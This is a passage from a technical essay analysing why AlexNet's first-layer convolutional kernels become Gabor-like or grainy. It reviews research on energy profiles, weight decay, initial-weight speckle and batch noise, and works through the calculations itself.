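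The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that the pressure towards non-Gaussian responses causes the shapes. Any kernel that becomes a small edge detector will respond to photographs with high kurtosis, whatever made it one.

### Whether convolution itself favours stripes

In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Isma Hadji and Richard Wildes argue that the stripes come from the structure of the network rather than from the images. (A band-pass filter responds to a limited range of frequencies, as a Gabor function does.) Their argument starts from a standard fact about waves. In one dimension, for a wave of frequency $u$ and a kernel $h$,

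$$\int e^{iu(x-a)}\,h(a)\,da \;=\; e^{iux} \int e^{-iua}\,h(a)\,da$$

The left side is the wave after convolution with the kernel, and the right side is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the position $x$. Convolution can therefore strengthen, weaken or shift a wave but never changes its frequency, so waves are the natural components for describing what a convolutional layer does. Waves go on for ever, but a kernel covers only a small area. Multiplying a wave by a window that fades towards the edges makes it local, and if the window is Gaussian, the result is a Gabor function. Hadji and Wildes conclude that networks should learn such filters in every convolutional layer, whatever the training data.

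To test this, Hadji and Wildes fitted the windowed wave to every convolutional kernel in three networks, including Caffe's 96-kernel copy of AlexNet. In AlexNet's first layer, the median error was under 0.04, about what they got by adding 6% noise to an ideal filter, and 95% of the errors were under 0.15. In later layers, the median was under 0.02 and 95% were under 0.04. The worst fits came from kernels that were flat or had no clear structure, which they attributed to an apparent failure of learning. That could also explain grainy kernels, but they didn't test it.

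The good fits in later layers are weaker evidence than they look. From the third layer on, AlexNet's kernels are only 3 × 3 pixels in each channel, and a model with several adjustable parameters can closely fit many patterns of nine weights. The paper also doesn't mention rescaling the kernels before the fit. Weights tend to be smaller in layers with more inputs, so without rescaling, the errors there would be smaller regardless of the kernels' shape.

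The theoretical argument also has a gap. The equation above holds for *every* kernel $h$, including pure speckle, so it can't explain why training would produce a Gabor function rather than noise. Hadji and Wildes address this by assuming that training pushes the kernels to cover as many possible inputs as they can. But 363 random kernels, one for each value in an 11 × 11 colour patch, could almost certainly represent every possible patch exactly. The argument also doesn't easily explain why ICA produces localised, oriented filters from separate patches without any convolution.

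*From basic network principles to neural architecture*, published by Ralph Linsker in 1986, gives evidence that Gabor-like filters can form without photographs. It describes a simulated network of several layers, in which a connection grows stronger when the activity at its two ends is correlated. Cells similar to Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells emerged, although Linsker had specified no preferred orientation and the network received no input from an environment.

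A network can have structure to learn from even when its input is random activity. *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity* (Davey, Grayden and Burkitt, 2022) derives mathematically how noise alone can drive the development of Linsker's round cells, which have a centre and an opposing surround. The structure comes from the initial distribution of connections. Cells that sit close together share many inputs, so their outputs are correlated even when the inputs are independent noise, and the next layer can learn from those correlations. AlexNet's first layer receives raw pixels directly, so if the pixels were white noise, it would have no such correlations to learn from.

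Linsker's result therefore shows that photographs aren't the only possible source of oriented filters, but Hadji and Wildes need a stronger result. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* supports the same conclusion as Linsker. It applied ICA to simulated patterns of spontaneous neural activity and fitted Gabor functions to the resulting filters. These inputs weren't photographs, but they had spatial structure.

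### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss approached the question through gradient descent. Instead of comparing kernels one by one, they measured the energy profile, which is how strongly a whole set of kernels responds to each principal component of image patches. For a principal component $u_i$ and kernels $w_1$ to $w_K$, the profile is

$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{(u_i \cdot w_1)^2 + (u_i \cdot w_2)^2 + \dots + (u_i \cdot w_K)^2}{K}}$$

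The principal components of photographs are approximately waves, ordered roughly from low to high frequency, so the profile is close to a frequency spectrum of the whole layer. If a layer had only two kernels, with responses of 0.6 and −0.8 to some component, then $e_i^2$ would be (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5 and $e_i$ would be about 0.71.

Trained networks turned out to have very similar profiles, with low sensitivity at both ends and a peak at intermediate frequencies. Chowers and Weiss worked mainly with VGG11 and ResNet18, two image networks newer than AlexNet. They trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The table gives correlations between pairs of profiles, where 1 means that two profiles rise and fall together exactly:

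| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG11 from different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with different numbers of first-layer kernels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 trained on true labels and on random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 after training and before | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Chowers and Weiss ran two experiments that count against the obvious explanation for Gabor-like first layers, which is that intermediate frequencies are the most useful for recognising objects. That explanation is plausible because very low frequencies depend a lot on lighting and very high ones are often noisy.

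They first trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random initial kernels. In the deeper networks, this made almost no difference to loss or accuracy on either the training or the validation images, evidently because later layers compensated. Low error alone therefore doesn't explain why training arrives at the usual profile, since random kernels with equal energy at all frequencies do about as well.

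The other experiment used random labels. A network can memorise a training set in which a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", but no set of frequencies is especially suited to meaningless categories. The profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels, and at only 0.03 to 0.14 with the untrained profiles. By this measure, a network that has learned nothing about objects has nearly the same first layer as one trained on true labels, so a tidy first layer isn't a reliable sign that a network has learned about objects.

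### A formula for the profile

If the task doesn't set the profile, the images or the training must. Chowers and Weiss derived a formula for a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer, doesn't set negative responses to zero, and outputs the sum of the kernels' responses, averaged over all positions. They assumed that the labels are uncorrelated with each individual principal component and that different patches of the same image are uncorrelated.

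In this network, gradient descent treats each principal component separately. Let $\lambda_i$ be the typical strength of component $i$ in the training patches and $\eta$ the learning rate. Each step covers a fraction $\eta\lambda_i^2$ of the remaining distance to a target value, so $t$ steps cover $1 - (1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t$ of the initial distance.

The target is the correlation between the component and the labels, divided by $\lambda_i^2$. By assumption there is no real correlation, but any finite training set contains chance ones, and their typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$. The target is therefore proportional to $\lambda_i/\lambda_i^2 = 1/\lambda_i$, which gives

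$$e_i \;\propto\; \frac{1 - (1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

plus a contribution from the initial weights, which is small if those weights are small. With $\eta = 0.1$, three components of different strengths develop like this:

| Training steps | Coarse pattern, λ = 1 | Medium pattern, λ = 0.1 | Fine pattern, λ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
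| 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 63 |
| No limit | 1 | 10 | 100 |

After 10 steps the kernels are mostly sensitive to the coarse pattern, after 1,000 to the medium one and after 100,000 to the fine one. A component needs about $1/(\eta\lambda^2)$ steps to get most of the way to its target, so one that is ten times weaker needs a hundred times as many. If strength is inversely proportional to frequency, as it roughly is in photographs, the peak frequency grows with the square root of the number of steps. At the same learning rate, reaching a peak of 0.5 cycles per pixel would take a hundred times as many steps as reaching 0.05.

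The last row of the table shows full whitening, where the strength of the layer's response, $e_i\lambda_i$, is 1 for every component (1 × 1, 10 × 0.1 and 100 × 0.01). After 1,000 steps the three products are 1, 0.63 and 0.01, so the layer has whitened the coarser patterns but still barely responds to the fine one. Atick and Redlich's rule also leaves the finest frequencies unwhitened, but to avoid amplifying noise, whereas here gradient descent hasn't run long enough to whiten them.

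The formula also implies that, in this model, longer training raises a layer's high-frequency energy. This complicates the rule of thumb that noisy kernels come from short training, although high-frequency energy need not be noise.

### How well the formula holds up

For five networks trained on ImageNet, the formula's profile had an average correlation of 0.90 with the real one. The correlation was 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with 0.1 for untrained weights. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps $t$ that gave the best match, so these results are fits with one adjustable number, not pure predictions. They report on 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 pixel kernels, so AlexNet's 11 × 11 kernels remain untested.

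In tests on real networks, trained first layers partly whitened their input. The correlation between positions 10 pixels apart was above 0.5 in the original red, green and blue values. Random kernels left it almost unchanged, while trained kernels reduced it to around 0.2. Perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

Two experiments in which Chowers and Weiss changed a supposed cause and observed the effect on the profile are more convincing. In the first, they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy each contained in a chosen principal component, which broke the assumption that labels and components are unrelated. For the 15th component, the correlation between the true-label and random-label profiles fell to around zero, as the theory implies. In the second, they amplified one component in every patch and left the labels unchanged. The profile changed, and the formula still matched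 it once they updated the formula with the component's new strength.

One of the assumptions is false for photographs, because patches of the same image are strongly correlated, as the paper's figure for pixels 10 apart indicates. The model also learns only from chance correlations, which is not how AlexNet recognises a leopard. AlexNet can combine responses in ways that a linear network can't, so its labels may depend on combinations of components even if each component alone is useless. The formula's success suggests that such combinations don't affect the first layer's overall spectrum much.

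### One gradient for every kernel

The formula describes the spectrum of the whole set, and the proof behind it rules out any explanation of the individual shapes. In the simple network, the gradient of the error $L$ for kernel $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = c\,(A\bar{w} - b)$$

where $c$ is the number of kernels and $\bar{w}$ is their average. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ depend only on the images and labels. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $k$, so every kernel receives exactly the same gradient and they all change in lockstep:

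$$w_k(t) = \bar{w}(t) + w_k(0)$$

(This assumes the initial average is zero.) After any amount of training, each kernel is a pattern shared by all kernels plus its own initial speckle, so the linear network can't develop vertical stripes in one kernel and a blue-yellow blob in another. It also can't remove the speckle, because the model leaves out weight decay.

Such variety wouldn't show up in the energy profile anyway. If we replace a kernel with vertical stripes and one with horizontal stripes with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, both new kernels are plaid-like. The profile stays the same, because $(a+b)^2/2 + (a-b)^2/2 = a^2 + b^2$ for any responses $a$ and $b$. This is the same freedom to rotate that whitening leaves open. Two networks can therefore have a correlation of 0.99 even if their kernels look quite different.

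In a real network, kernels do receive different gradients. AlexNet sets negative responses to zero, so each kernel learns only from the patches to which it responds positively, and later layers weight each kernel's output differently. Small differences in the initial weights can then grow into different patterns.

### Competition between frequencies

*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) studies another linear network, in which a kernel can end up with only a few frequencies. The network has a single kernel as large as the image, followed by a layer with separate weights for every position and class. The class averages therefore matter, unlike in Chowers and Weiss's model.

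Pinson and colleagues divided the class averages into patterns, from those that separate broad groups of classes to those that separate similar ones. The network learned the patterns in rapid stages, broad distinctions first. Within each stage, frequencies compete. While the kernel's weights are small, the power $|k_j|^2$ of wave $j$ in the kernel changes according to

$$\frac{d\,|k_j|^2}{dt} \;\propto\; |k_j|^2\, F_j\,(s - a)$$

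where $F_j$ is the amplitude of that wave in the pattern, $s$ is how strongly the network should eventually express the pattern, and $a$ is how strongly it does so now. Suppose two waves start out equally weak, with $F$ equal to 0.8 and 0.4. Both grow exponentially, one at twice the rate of the other. By the time the stronger wave has grown 10,000-fold in power, the weaker has grown only 100-fold. Once $a$ reaches $s$, growth stops for both, so the weaker wave never catches up. A wave that won an earlier stage also has a head start in the next one.

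The kernel therefore ends up with the frequencies that dominate the patterns in the data, whether they are high or low. This differs from the common claim that networks learn low frequencies first. The dominant frequencies are often low, because broad differences in shape are mostly low-frequency, but a dataset whose classes differed mainly in fine texture should produce fine-striped kernels early. When Pinson and colleagues trained the network on four CIFAR-10 classes, the kernel was a sparse mixture of dominant frequencies throughout. A comparable network without convolution learned mixtures of the complete patterns instead. So convolution affects what the first layer learns, and this comparison is better evidence for that than the argument from waves.

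The two linear theories predict different outcomes for long training. In the formula of Chowers and Weiss, finer and finer components keep growing until the layer whitens its input completely. In the model of Pinson and colleagues, growth stops once the network has learned the class differences, and frequencies that haven't grown by then stay close to their small initial values. Grain in a finished kernel could therefore be either fine detail learned late in training or speckle left over from initialization. Pinson and colleagues also trained deeper networks with 8 × 8 kernels, with and without nonlinear steps, and both kinds again learned in stages. Those experiments tracked the order of learning rather than the frequencies in the kernels, so they don't settle which theory fits AlexNet better.

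### Why the stripes stay in one place

A kernel with few frequencies can still be a wave that fills its whole square. Gabor-like kernels instead fade towards the edges, which linear theories don't explain.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, obtained localised kernels from ordinary training without rewarding sparsity. They mostly studied a single neuron that sets negative responses to zero, trained to distinguish two classes of random one-dimensional signals. The classes differed only in the distance over which nearby values were correlated. Early in training, an amplifying term in the equations determines the shape of the weights. If that term grows faster than linearly, weights in a region where they are already large outgrow the rest, and the kernel becomes concentrated there. Otherwise the weights form a wave or become flat.

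Whether the kernels become localised depends on how the individual input values are distributed. Values that bunch at two extremes, such as pixels that are either black or white, have negative excess kurtosis and lead to localised kernels, while values with clearly positive excess kurtosis don't. For the black-or-white case, the equations also correctly predicted the kernel's final position in the signal in 26 of 28 runs with different initial weights.

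These results weaken the case for treating a trained network as a form of ICA. Lufkin and colleagues proved that inputs from elliptical distributions, a broad class, lead to wave-shaped weights in this neuron even when its responses have infinite kurtosis, and their simulations agreed. High kurtosis in the responses is therefore not enough to make a kernel local. ICA, by contrast, found localised filters in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, well inside the range where the neuron learns waves. Two methods can evidently produce similar filters for different reasons, so the resemblance between AlexNet's kernels and ICA filters does not establish what causes the kernels' shape.

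The artificial signals differ greatly from photographs, and when the researchers trained all the weights of a larger network, some kernels stayed spread out. None of their networks produced the orientation or phase preferences of AlexNet's kernels. The researchers suggest that noise in the inputs or responses may be one missing factor, since an earlier model of efficient coding had linked orientation selectivity to noise. ICA and sparse coding produce oriented filters from photographs, but nobody seems to have derived them for a network that learns only from labels.

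## Noise from initial weights, training length and weight decay

The best-known explanation for grainy kernels is a rule of thumb from the Stanford notes *Cs231n Visualizing Convnets*, which treat them as a sign of short training or weak regularisation. The notes connect weak regularisation with overfitting, in which the network learns accidental details of the training images. Some teachers also blame a badly chosen learning rate. The notes give no measurements to support the rule, but it has a plausible mechanism, and AlexNet's published training settings are detailed enough to check whether it applies to that network.

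### How the initial speckle fades

Take a single linear kernel trained to reduce a squared error, and follow one wave in it. Let $a$ be the amount of that wave in the kernel, $a^*$ the amount that would minimise the error, and $\lambda$ the wave's typical strength in the photographs. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\delta$, each training step changes $a$ as follows:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t - \eta\left[\lambda^2 (a_t - a^*) + \delta a_t\right]$$

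The strength $\lambda$ is squared because it matters twice. A wrong amount of a wave affects the output only in proportion to how strong the wave is in the photographs, and the gradient then multiplies the resulting error by the wave's strength again. After $t$ steps,

$$a_t = \underbrace{\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\delta}\,a^*\,(1-s^t)}_{\text{learned}} + \underbrace{s^t a_0}_{\text{left over}}, \qquad s = 1-\eta(\lambda^2+\delta)$$

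The second term is the initial speckle, which shrinks by the same fraction at every step. Without weight decay, that fraction is $\eta\lambda^2$, which is tiny for fine patterns. At a learning rate of 0.1, a wave of strength 1 loses half its initial speckle in 7 steps, a wave of strength 0.1 in about 700, and a wave of strength 0.01 in about 69,000. Photographs are about eight times weaker at 0.4 cycles per pixel than at 0.05, so speckle at 0.4 takes about 64 times as long to fade. If training stops early, the kernels have a smooth coarse structure with fine grain left from the initial weights, as the course notes describe.

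If the photographs don't contain a wave, $\lambda$ is zero and the error doesn't depend on $a$. Only weight decay can then remove the speckle, however long the network trains. In the linear network of Chowers and Weiss, only weight decay can remove even coarse speckle, because all the kernels share one gradient.

Both parts of the rule therefore make sense. Weak weight decay can also produce grain through the learned term. The factor $\lambda^2/(\lambda^2+\delta)$ suppresses weak waves, but when $\delta$ is close to zero, the network can learn fine detail from chance correlations in its training set. This is closer to what the notes call overfitting, and it gets worse with longer training.

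### AlexNet's own settings

Krizhevsky and colleagues drew the initial weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained on batches of 128 photographs for roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million images. The learning rate started at 0.01, and they divided it by ten whenever the error on held-out images stopped improving, which happened three times. Each step updated every weight $w$ by the rule

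$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v - 0.0005\,\varepsilon\, w - \varepsilon\, g, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the average gradient over the batch, and 0.0005 is the weight decay. Each weight change $v$ includes 90% of the previous change, a technique called momentum. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton considered the decay important for learning because it reduced the error even on the training images.

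To see what happens to speckle that the photographs don't affect, set $g$ to zero. The change $v$ then settles at the value where it reproduces itself, $v = 0.9v - 0.0005\,\varepsilon w$, so

$$v = -\frac{0.0005 \times 0.01}{1-0.9}\,w = -0.00005\,w$$

Weight decay removes 0.005% of each weight per step, which halves it in about 13,900 steps. A pass through the training set takes 1,200,000/128 = 9,375 steps, so the half-life is about 1.5 passes. The next table shows how much speckle is left, both as weights and as energy (the squared weights).

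| Passes at learning rate 0.01 | Initial speckle left | Energy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| 30 | under 0.0001% | practically none |

The first row fits the rule well. Ricci and colleagues saw rough Gabor-like shapes appear in their AlexNet within about 10,000 steps. Under AlexNet's original settings, weight decay would have removed only about 40% of the initial speckle by then. If training stopped at that point, the filters would have recognisable stripes with much of the speckle still on top.

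Speckle left over from the initial weights is a poor explanation for the noise in the finished AlexNet's filters. Each of the three learning-rate cuts slowed weight decay tenfold, so how much speckle survived depends on when the cuts came, which is unpublished. But for even 10% of it to survive, the first cut would have had to come within the first five passes through the training data, when the network was presumably still improving quickly.

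The initial speckle was also weak, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even if weight decay removed none of it, it would make up only 1.7% of the energy of a striped kernel, like the earlier Gabor example, whose strongest brightness weight had grown to 0.3. In the speckled example used for the noise measurements, speckle makes up 12% of the energy.

A kernel whose response is negative for every patch receives no gradient and never learns, so weight decay would shrink its weights from about 0.01 to about 0.00000001 over 30 passes through the training data. In a picture that rescales each kernel's contrast separately, it would still look like white noise, and a viewer could easily mistake it for a badly trained kernel that affects the output.

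The calculation leaves out an important possibility, that the gradient preserves some of the speckle. Later layers can adapt to whatever the first layer provides, as they did when Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at random weights. If later layers come to rely on a detail that began as noise, the gradient will keep weight decay from removing it.

The result does not apply to every trained copy of AlexNet, so the calculation has to be repeated with each copy's training settings. For example, with a weight decay of 0.0001, batches of 256, and learning rate cuts after 30 and 60 passes through the training data, 21% of the noise from the initial weights would remain after 90 passes.

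### Noise from random batches

Training also creates noise. A batch of 128 photographs gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and the error in that estimate pushes the weights in a random direction at every step. This continues until training ends, so weight decay never removes the noise completely.

The size of this noise follows from a balance. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gradient error for one wave, $\beta$ the momentum (0.9), and $h$ the curvature of the error along that wave, meaning how quickly the gradient grows as the wave's amount moves away from its best value. In the linear model, $h$ is $\lambda^2$. Because of momentum, each gradient error eventually moves the kernel by $\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ times its own size, so each step adds a variance of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(1-\beta)^2$. Meanwhile, curvature and decay together shrink existing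 deviations by a fraction $\varepsilon(h+\delta)/(1-\beta)$ per step, and shrink their variance $V$ by twice that fraction. The two effects cancel when

$$V \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma^2}{2(1-\beta)(h+\delta)}$$

The noise therefore grows with the learning rate, which may be why some versions of the rule mention it. The formula assumes that:

- the error is shaped like a simple bowl around the best weights, and different waves don't affect each other;
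- gradient errors are independent from step to step and keep the same variance;
- each step is small, and the learning rate stays constant for long enough to reach the balance.

The assumption of independence is wrong, and this matters for fine patterns. AlexNet's training uses every image once before repeating any, so a photograph that hasn't yet appeared in a pass must appear later in it, and much of the error cancels over a full pass. This cancellation is greatest in waves that retain their noise for a pass or longer, so the formula probably overstates their noise. Random cropping of the photographs and dropout, which switches off random neurons in later layers during training, add errors that don't cancel this way.

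It may seem that batch noise should be strongest at high frequencies, where the curvature $h$ is small. But the gradient errors are smaller there too, for the same reason that the gradients are. In the linear model, $\sigma^2 = r\lambda^2/B$, where $r$ is the average squared error of the output and $B$ is the batch size. The formula becomes

$$V \approx \frac{\varepsilon\, r}{2(1-\beta)B}\cdot\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\delta}$$

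The first factor is the same for every wave. The second is close to 1 for strong waves and falls towards zero for waves so weak that decay dominates. With AlexNet's weight decay, the second factor is almost 1 for a wave of strength 1, 0.95 for strength 0.1 and 0.17 for strength 0.01. Batch noise should therefore look roughly white at a constant learning rate, with somewhat less noise in the very finest waves.

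When the learning rate drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the variance at balance falls to a tenth of its old value, but the kernel also moves toward it ten times more slowly. Strong waves still adjust quickly because of their curvature. Waves with almost no curvature depend on weight decay, whose half-life is now about 15 passes. After another cut, the half-life is about 150 passes, which is longer than AlexNet's whole training.

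Suppose Krizhevsky and colleagues cut the rate after 30, 50 and 70 passes. These dates are invented for illustration. With $r$ held constant, the noise variance in the linear model then develops as follows, where 100% is the first factor in the formula at the initial learning rate:

| Stage | Coarse pattern, λ = 1 | Medium pattern, λ = 0.1 | Fine pattern, λ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 30 passes at 0.01 | 100% | 95% | 17% |
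| After 20 more at 0.001 | 10% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| After 20 more at 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| After 20 more at 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

At the first learning-rate cut, the fine pattern has the least noise of the three. By the end it has the most, about 26 times as much as the coarse one, because the second cut effectively freezes its noise. So a well-trained network could end up with fine-grained noise unrelated to its initial weights, and longer training at the final learning rate would hardly reduce it.

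That grain might be too faint to see. If $r$ were 0.25, 100% in the table would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the noise left in the fine pattern would have a standard deviation of about 0.0016. That is small compared with a strong kernel's weights, but the value of $r$ is made up and a real first layer isn't a single linear kernel. Someone would have to measure the variance and curvature of AlexNet's gradients to know whether batch noise is a plausible cause.

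### Experiments on weight decay

*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) studies why networks are more sensitive to some image frequencies than others. It also derives the factor $\lambda^2/(\lambda^2+\delta)$ for a one-layer linear network, then considers networks with more layers.

They argue that depth makes weight decay more selective. Suppose a wave passes through $L$ layers that each multiply it by $m$, so that its overall strength at the output is $q = m^L$. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared multipliers, $Lm^2$, which equals $L\,|q|^{2/L}$. With one layer, the penalty for a wave with $q = 0.01$ is one ten-thousandth of the penalty for a wave with $q = 1$, so the network can keep many weak waves with little penalty. The ratio rises to a hundredth with two layers and a tenth with four. A deeper network therefore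 reduces its penalty more by dropping weak waves altogether and keeping the ones that are common in its training images.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on nonlinear networks by adding a small amount of each wave to images and measuring how much the output changed. They trained some networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies with the low frequencies removed. In networks whose kernels were as large as the image, adding layers or increasing weight decay made sensitivity follow the frequencies of the training images more closely. Increasing weight decay had a similar effect in a smaller network with ordinary kernels. The effect of depth was less clear in VGG networks trained on ordinary photographs, where the deepest were less sensitive to both low and high frequencies. The predictions could also fail in networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers,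 and in networks trained with a contrastive loss. The only AlexNet in the study was a small version adapted to contrastive training, so it's not much of a guide to the original.

Networks trained on images with no low-frequency content unexpectedly remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies. Speckle left over from the initial weights would produce this sensitivity, so Godfrey and colleagues compared the trained networks with untrained ones. In many cases the untrained networks were less sensitive to these frequencies, so the researchers ruled out leftover weights and instead suspected the nonlinear steps, small kernels and pooling (the merging of neighbouring responses).

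I don't think this completely rules out leftovers from the initial weights, because the test measured the output of the whole network, and later layers that grow during training can amplify an unchanged remnant in the first layer. But it shows that sensitivity to a frequency missing from the training images can have other causes.

Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, looked at first-layer kernels themselves. He trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes in three ways and compared the high-frequency energy of the 3 × 3 kernels at the end with the energy at the start:

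| Training | High-frequency energy, end ÷ start | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 5.5 | 92.03% |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | 2.4 | 94.46% |
| Dropout | 2.6 | 91.65% |

Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, which lets coarse patterns through and blocks fine ones. The table supports only a weaker claim, because its ratios don't give the share of a kernel's energy at high frequencies. Weight decay limits the growth of all weights, so it could lower high-frequency energy without changing that share. Doubling every weight in a kernel, for example, would quadruple its high-frequency energy and leave the share the same. The overall size of the weights is also a poor guide in ResNet-18, because the network rescales each kernel's output to a standard range before using it.

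In a preliminary experiment by Lu, a small network had to fit a sum of three sine waves. Moderate weight decay reduced the variance it explained by 3% for the slowest wave, 43% for the middle one and 34% for the fastest. Decay affected the slowest wave much less than the other two, but a true low-pass filter would have reduced the fastest wave the most. However, these waves were part of the function the network had to learn, not of an image or a kernel.

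High-frequency energy grew in all three ResNet runs, including the most accurate one, which is the most useful finding for the Stanford rule. By the decay calculation, only about 0.006% of the initial speckle should remain in the run with weight decay, so practically all the high-frequency energy at the end is new. Lu calls the build-up in the unregularised network noise, but the new energy could be either irregular grain or sharp edges, because a 3 × 3 kernel has only nine frequency bins, too few to tell them apart.

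### Kernels during training

A record of the same kernels over time would make it easier to separate speckle left from the initial weights from detail learned in training. Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, published something close to such a record for AlexNet, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know what a network learns if its images imitate human vision, which is sharp in the centre and less precise around it. They trained AlexNets on four versions of 90,000 photographs of 20 kinds of scene: almost unaltered, blurred all over, blurred only away from the centre, or with the outer parts scrambled into texture. The paper shows the first-layer kernels as they developed from their random initial weights.

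Training used the same batch size, momentum, weight decay and initial learning rate as the original AlexNet, and lasted 120 passes instead of 90. But each pass through the 90,000 images took only about 700 steps, and the researchers halved the learning rate after 30 passes and again after 60. According to the decay calculation, about 12% of the initial speckle would remain at the end, more than in AlexNet after five passes through ImageNet. Whether training is long enough to remove the speckle therefore depends on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate and the weight decay, and the number of passes alone can be very misleading.

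After training, the networks' kernels reflected their training images. The network trained on uniformly blurred photographs had mostly coarse stripes, while the one trained on almost unaltered photographs also had fine ones. The network whose images were blurred only away from the centre also learned some fine-striped kernels. But when Deza and Konkle tested it on filtered photographs, the network as a whole relied on low frequencies. They suggest that its later layers outweighed the fine kernels. This mismatch is a good reason not to infer the contents of a first layer from the sensitivity of a whole network, including from the results of Godfrey and colleagues.

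The uniformly blurred network is close to a natural experiment on how much of the initial weights survives training. The blur had a standard deviation of about 3.5 pixels, which reduces any wave above 0.25 cycles per pixel to less than a millionth of its strength. Above that frequency the kernels received almost no gradient and therefore almost no batch noise, so weight decay alone should have determined their energy. If the 12% estimate is right, these kernels should contain faint white speckle, visible above 0.25 cycles per pixel and equal to 12% of what they started with. This prediction is untested because Deza and Konkle tested frequencies by measuring the network's accuracy, not the kernels' spectra.

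### Longer training and finer detail

All of this seems to conflict with Chowers and Weiss's formula, in which longer training makes a first layer *more* sensitive to high frequencies.

Part of the confusion is that "frequency" can describe either an image or the function a network computes. The common claim that networks learn low frequencies first often refers to the *function*, whose frequency is how abruptly the output changes as the input changes. A network whose answer flipped back and forth as a photograph got steadily brighter would compute a high-frequency function, even though uniform brightness is the lowest image frequency.

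Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured function frequency by gradually blending one photograph into another and recording how the network's output changed. As training went on, the output changed more smoothly between photographs of the same class and more abruptly between photographs of different classes. So function frequency doesn't simply rise with training, and neither trend is evidence about stripes or grain in a kernel. In a separate test of image frequencies, they found that networks most readily learned functions that depended on the low frequencies common in photographs. That agrees with the order of learning in Chowers and Weiss's formula.

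Counting leftover speckle and learned detail separately resolves the rest of the conflict. Chowers and Weiss's formula mainly describes the learned detail, while the single-kernel equation gives both, with and without weight decay. The values below are for the fine pattern of strength 0.01, with its target set to 100 as before. The learning rate is 0.1, the effective value of AlexNet's initial rate of 0.01 with momentum.

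| Training steps | Learned, no decay | Learned, decay 0.0005 | Speckle left, no decay | Speckle left, decay 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 90% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 63 | 17 | 37% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 100 | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Longer training removes speckle while adding learned detail, and both contribute to the energy at high frequencies. That energy can therefore fall and then rise, or rise throughout, depending on the size of the initial weights. Two people who compare networks at different points in training could reach opposite conclusions even if their measurements are correct.

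Weight decay also limits the learned part. With targets proportional to $1/\lambda$, as in the whitening formula, the learned amount approaches $\lambda/(\lambda^2+\delta)$, which is largest at $\lambda = \sqrt{\delta}$ and falls for weaker waves. For very weak waves, this limit equals the amount a network without decay would learn in $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps. With AlexNet's values, that is 20,000 steps, or about two passes. The number of steps Chowers and Weiss fitted to networks trained with weight decay may therefore partly reflect the decay rather than the length of training.

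In this simple model, AlexNet's weight decay would have removed nearly all the initial speckle within about ten passes through the training data, and the learned detail would also have been close to its maximum by then. If the real network behaved similarly, stopping too early can't explain grain in its finished kernels. The more plausible sources within training are then batch noise that remained after the learning rate was cut and fine detail that the network learned.

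## Marks left by stride, two-GPU training and the image data

Longer training would not change AlexNet's stride, its split across two graphics processors (GPUs) or the photographs it learned from. Each could affect which frequencies the kernels contain, but that doesn't mean it produces irregular grain.

### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, visualized AlexNet's features to look for faults in the network. They described the first-layer kernels as a mix of very high and very low frequencies, with little in between. They also saw aliasing in the second layer, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

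A second-layer kernel can't be viewed directly as an image, so "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" traces responses back to the pixels. The method keeps one strong response, sets the layer's other responses to zero and runs the network's steps in reverse, using the same kernels flipped vertically and horizontally. The result is roughly the pattern in the photograph that caused the response.

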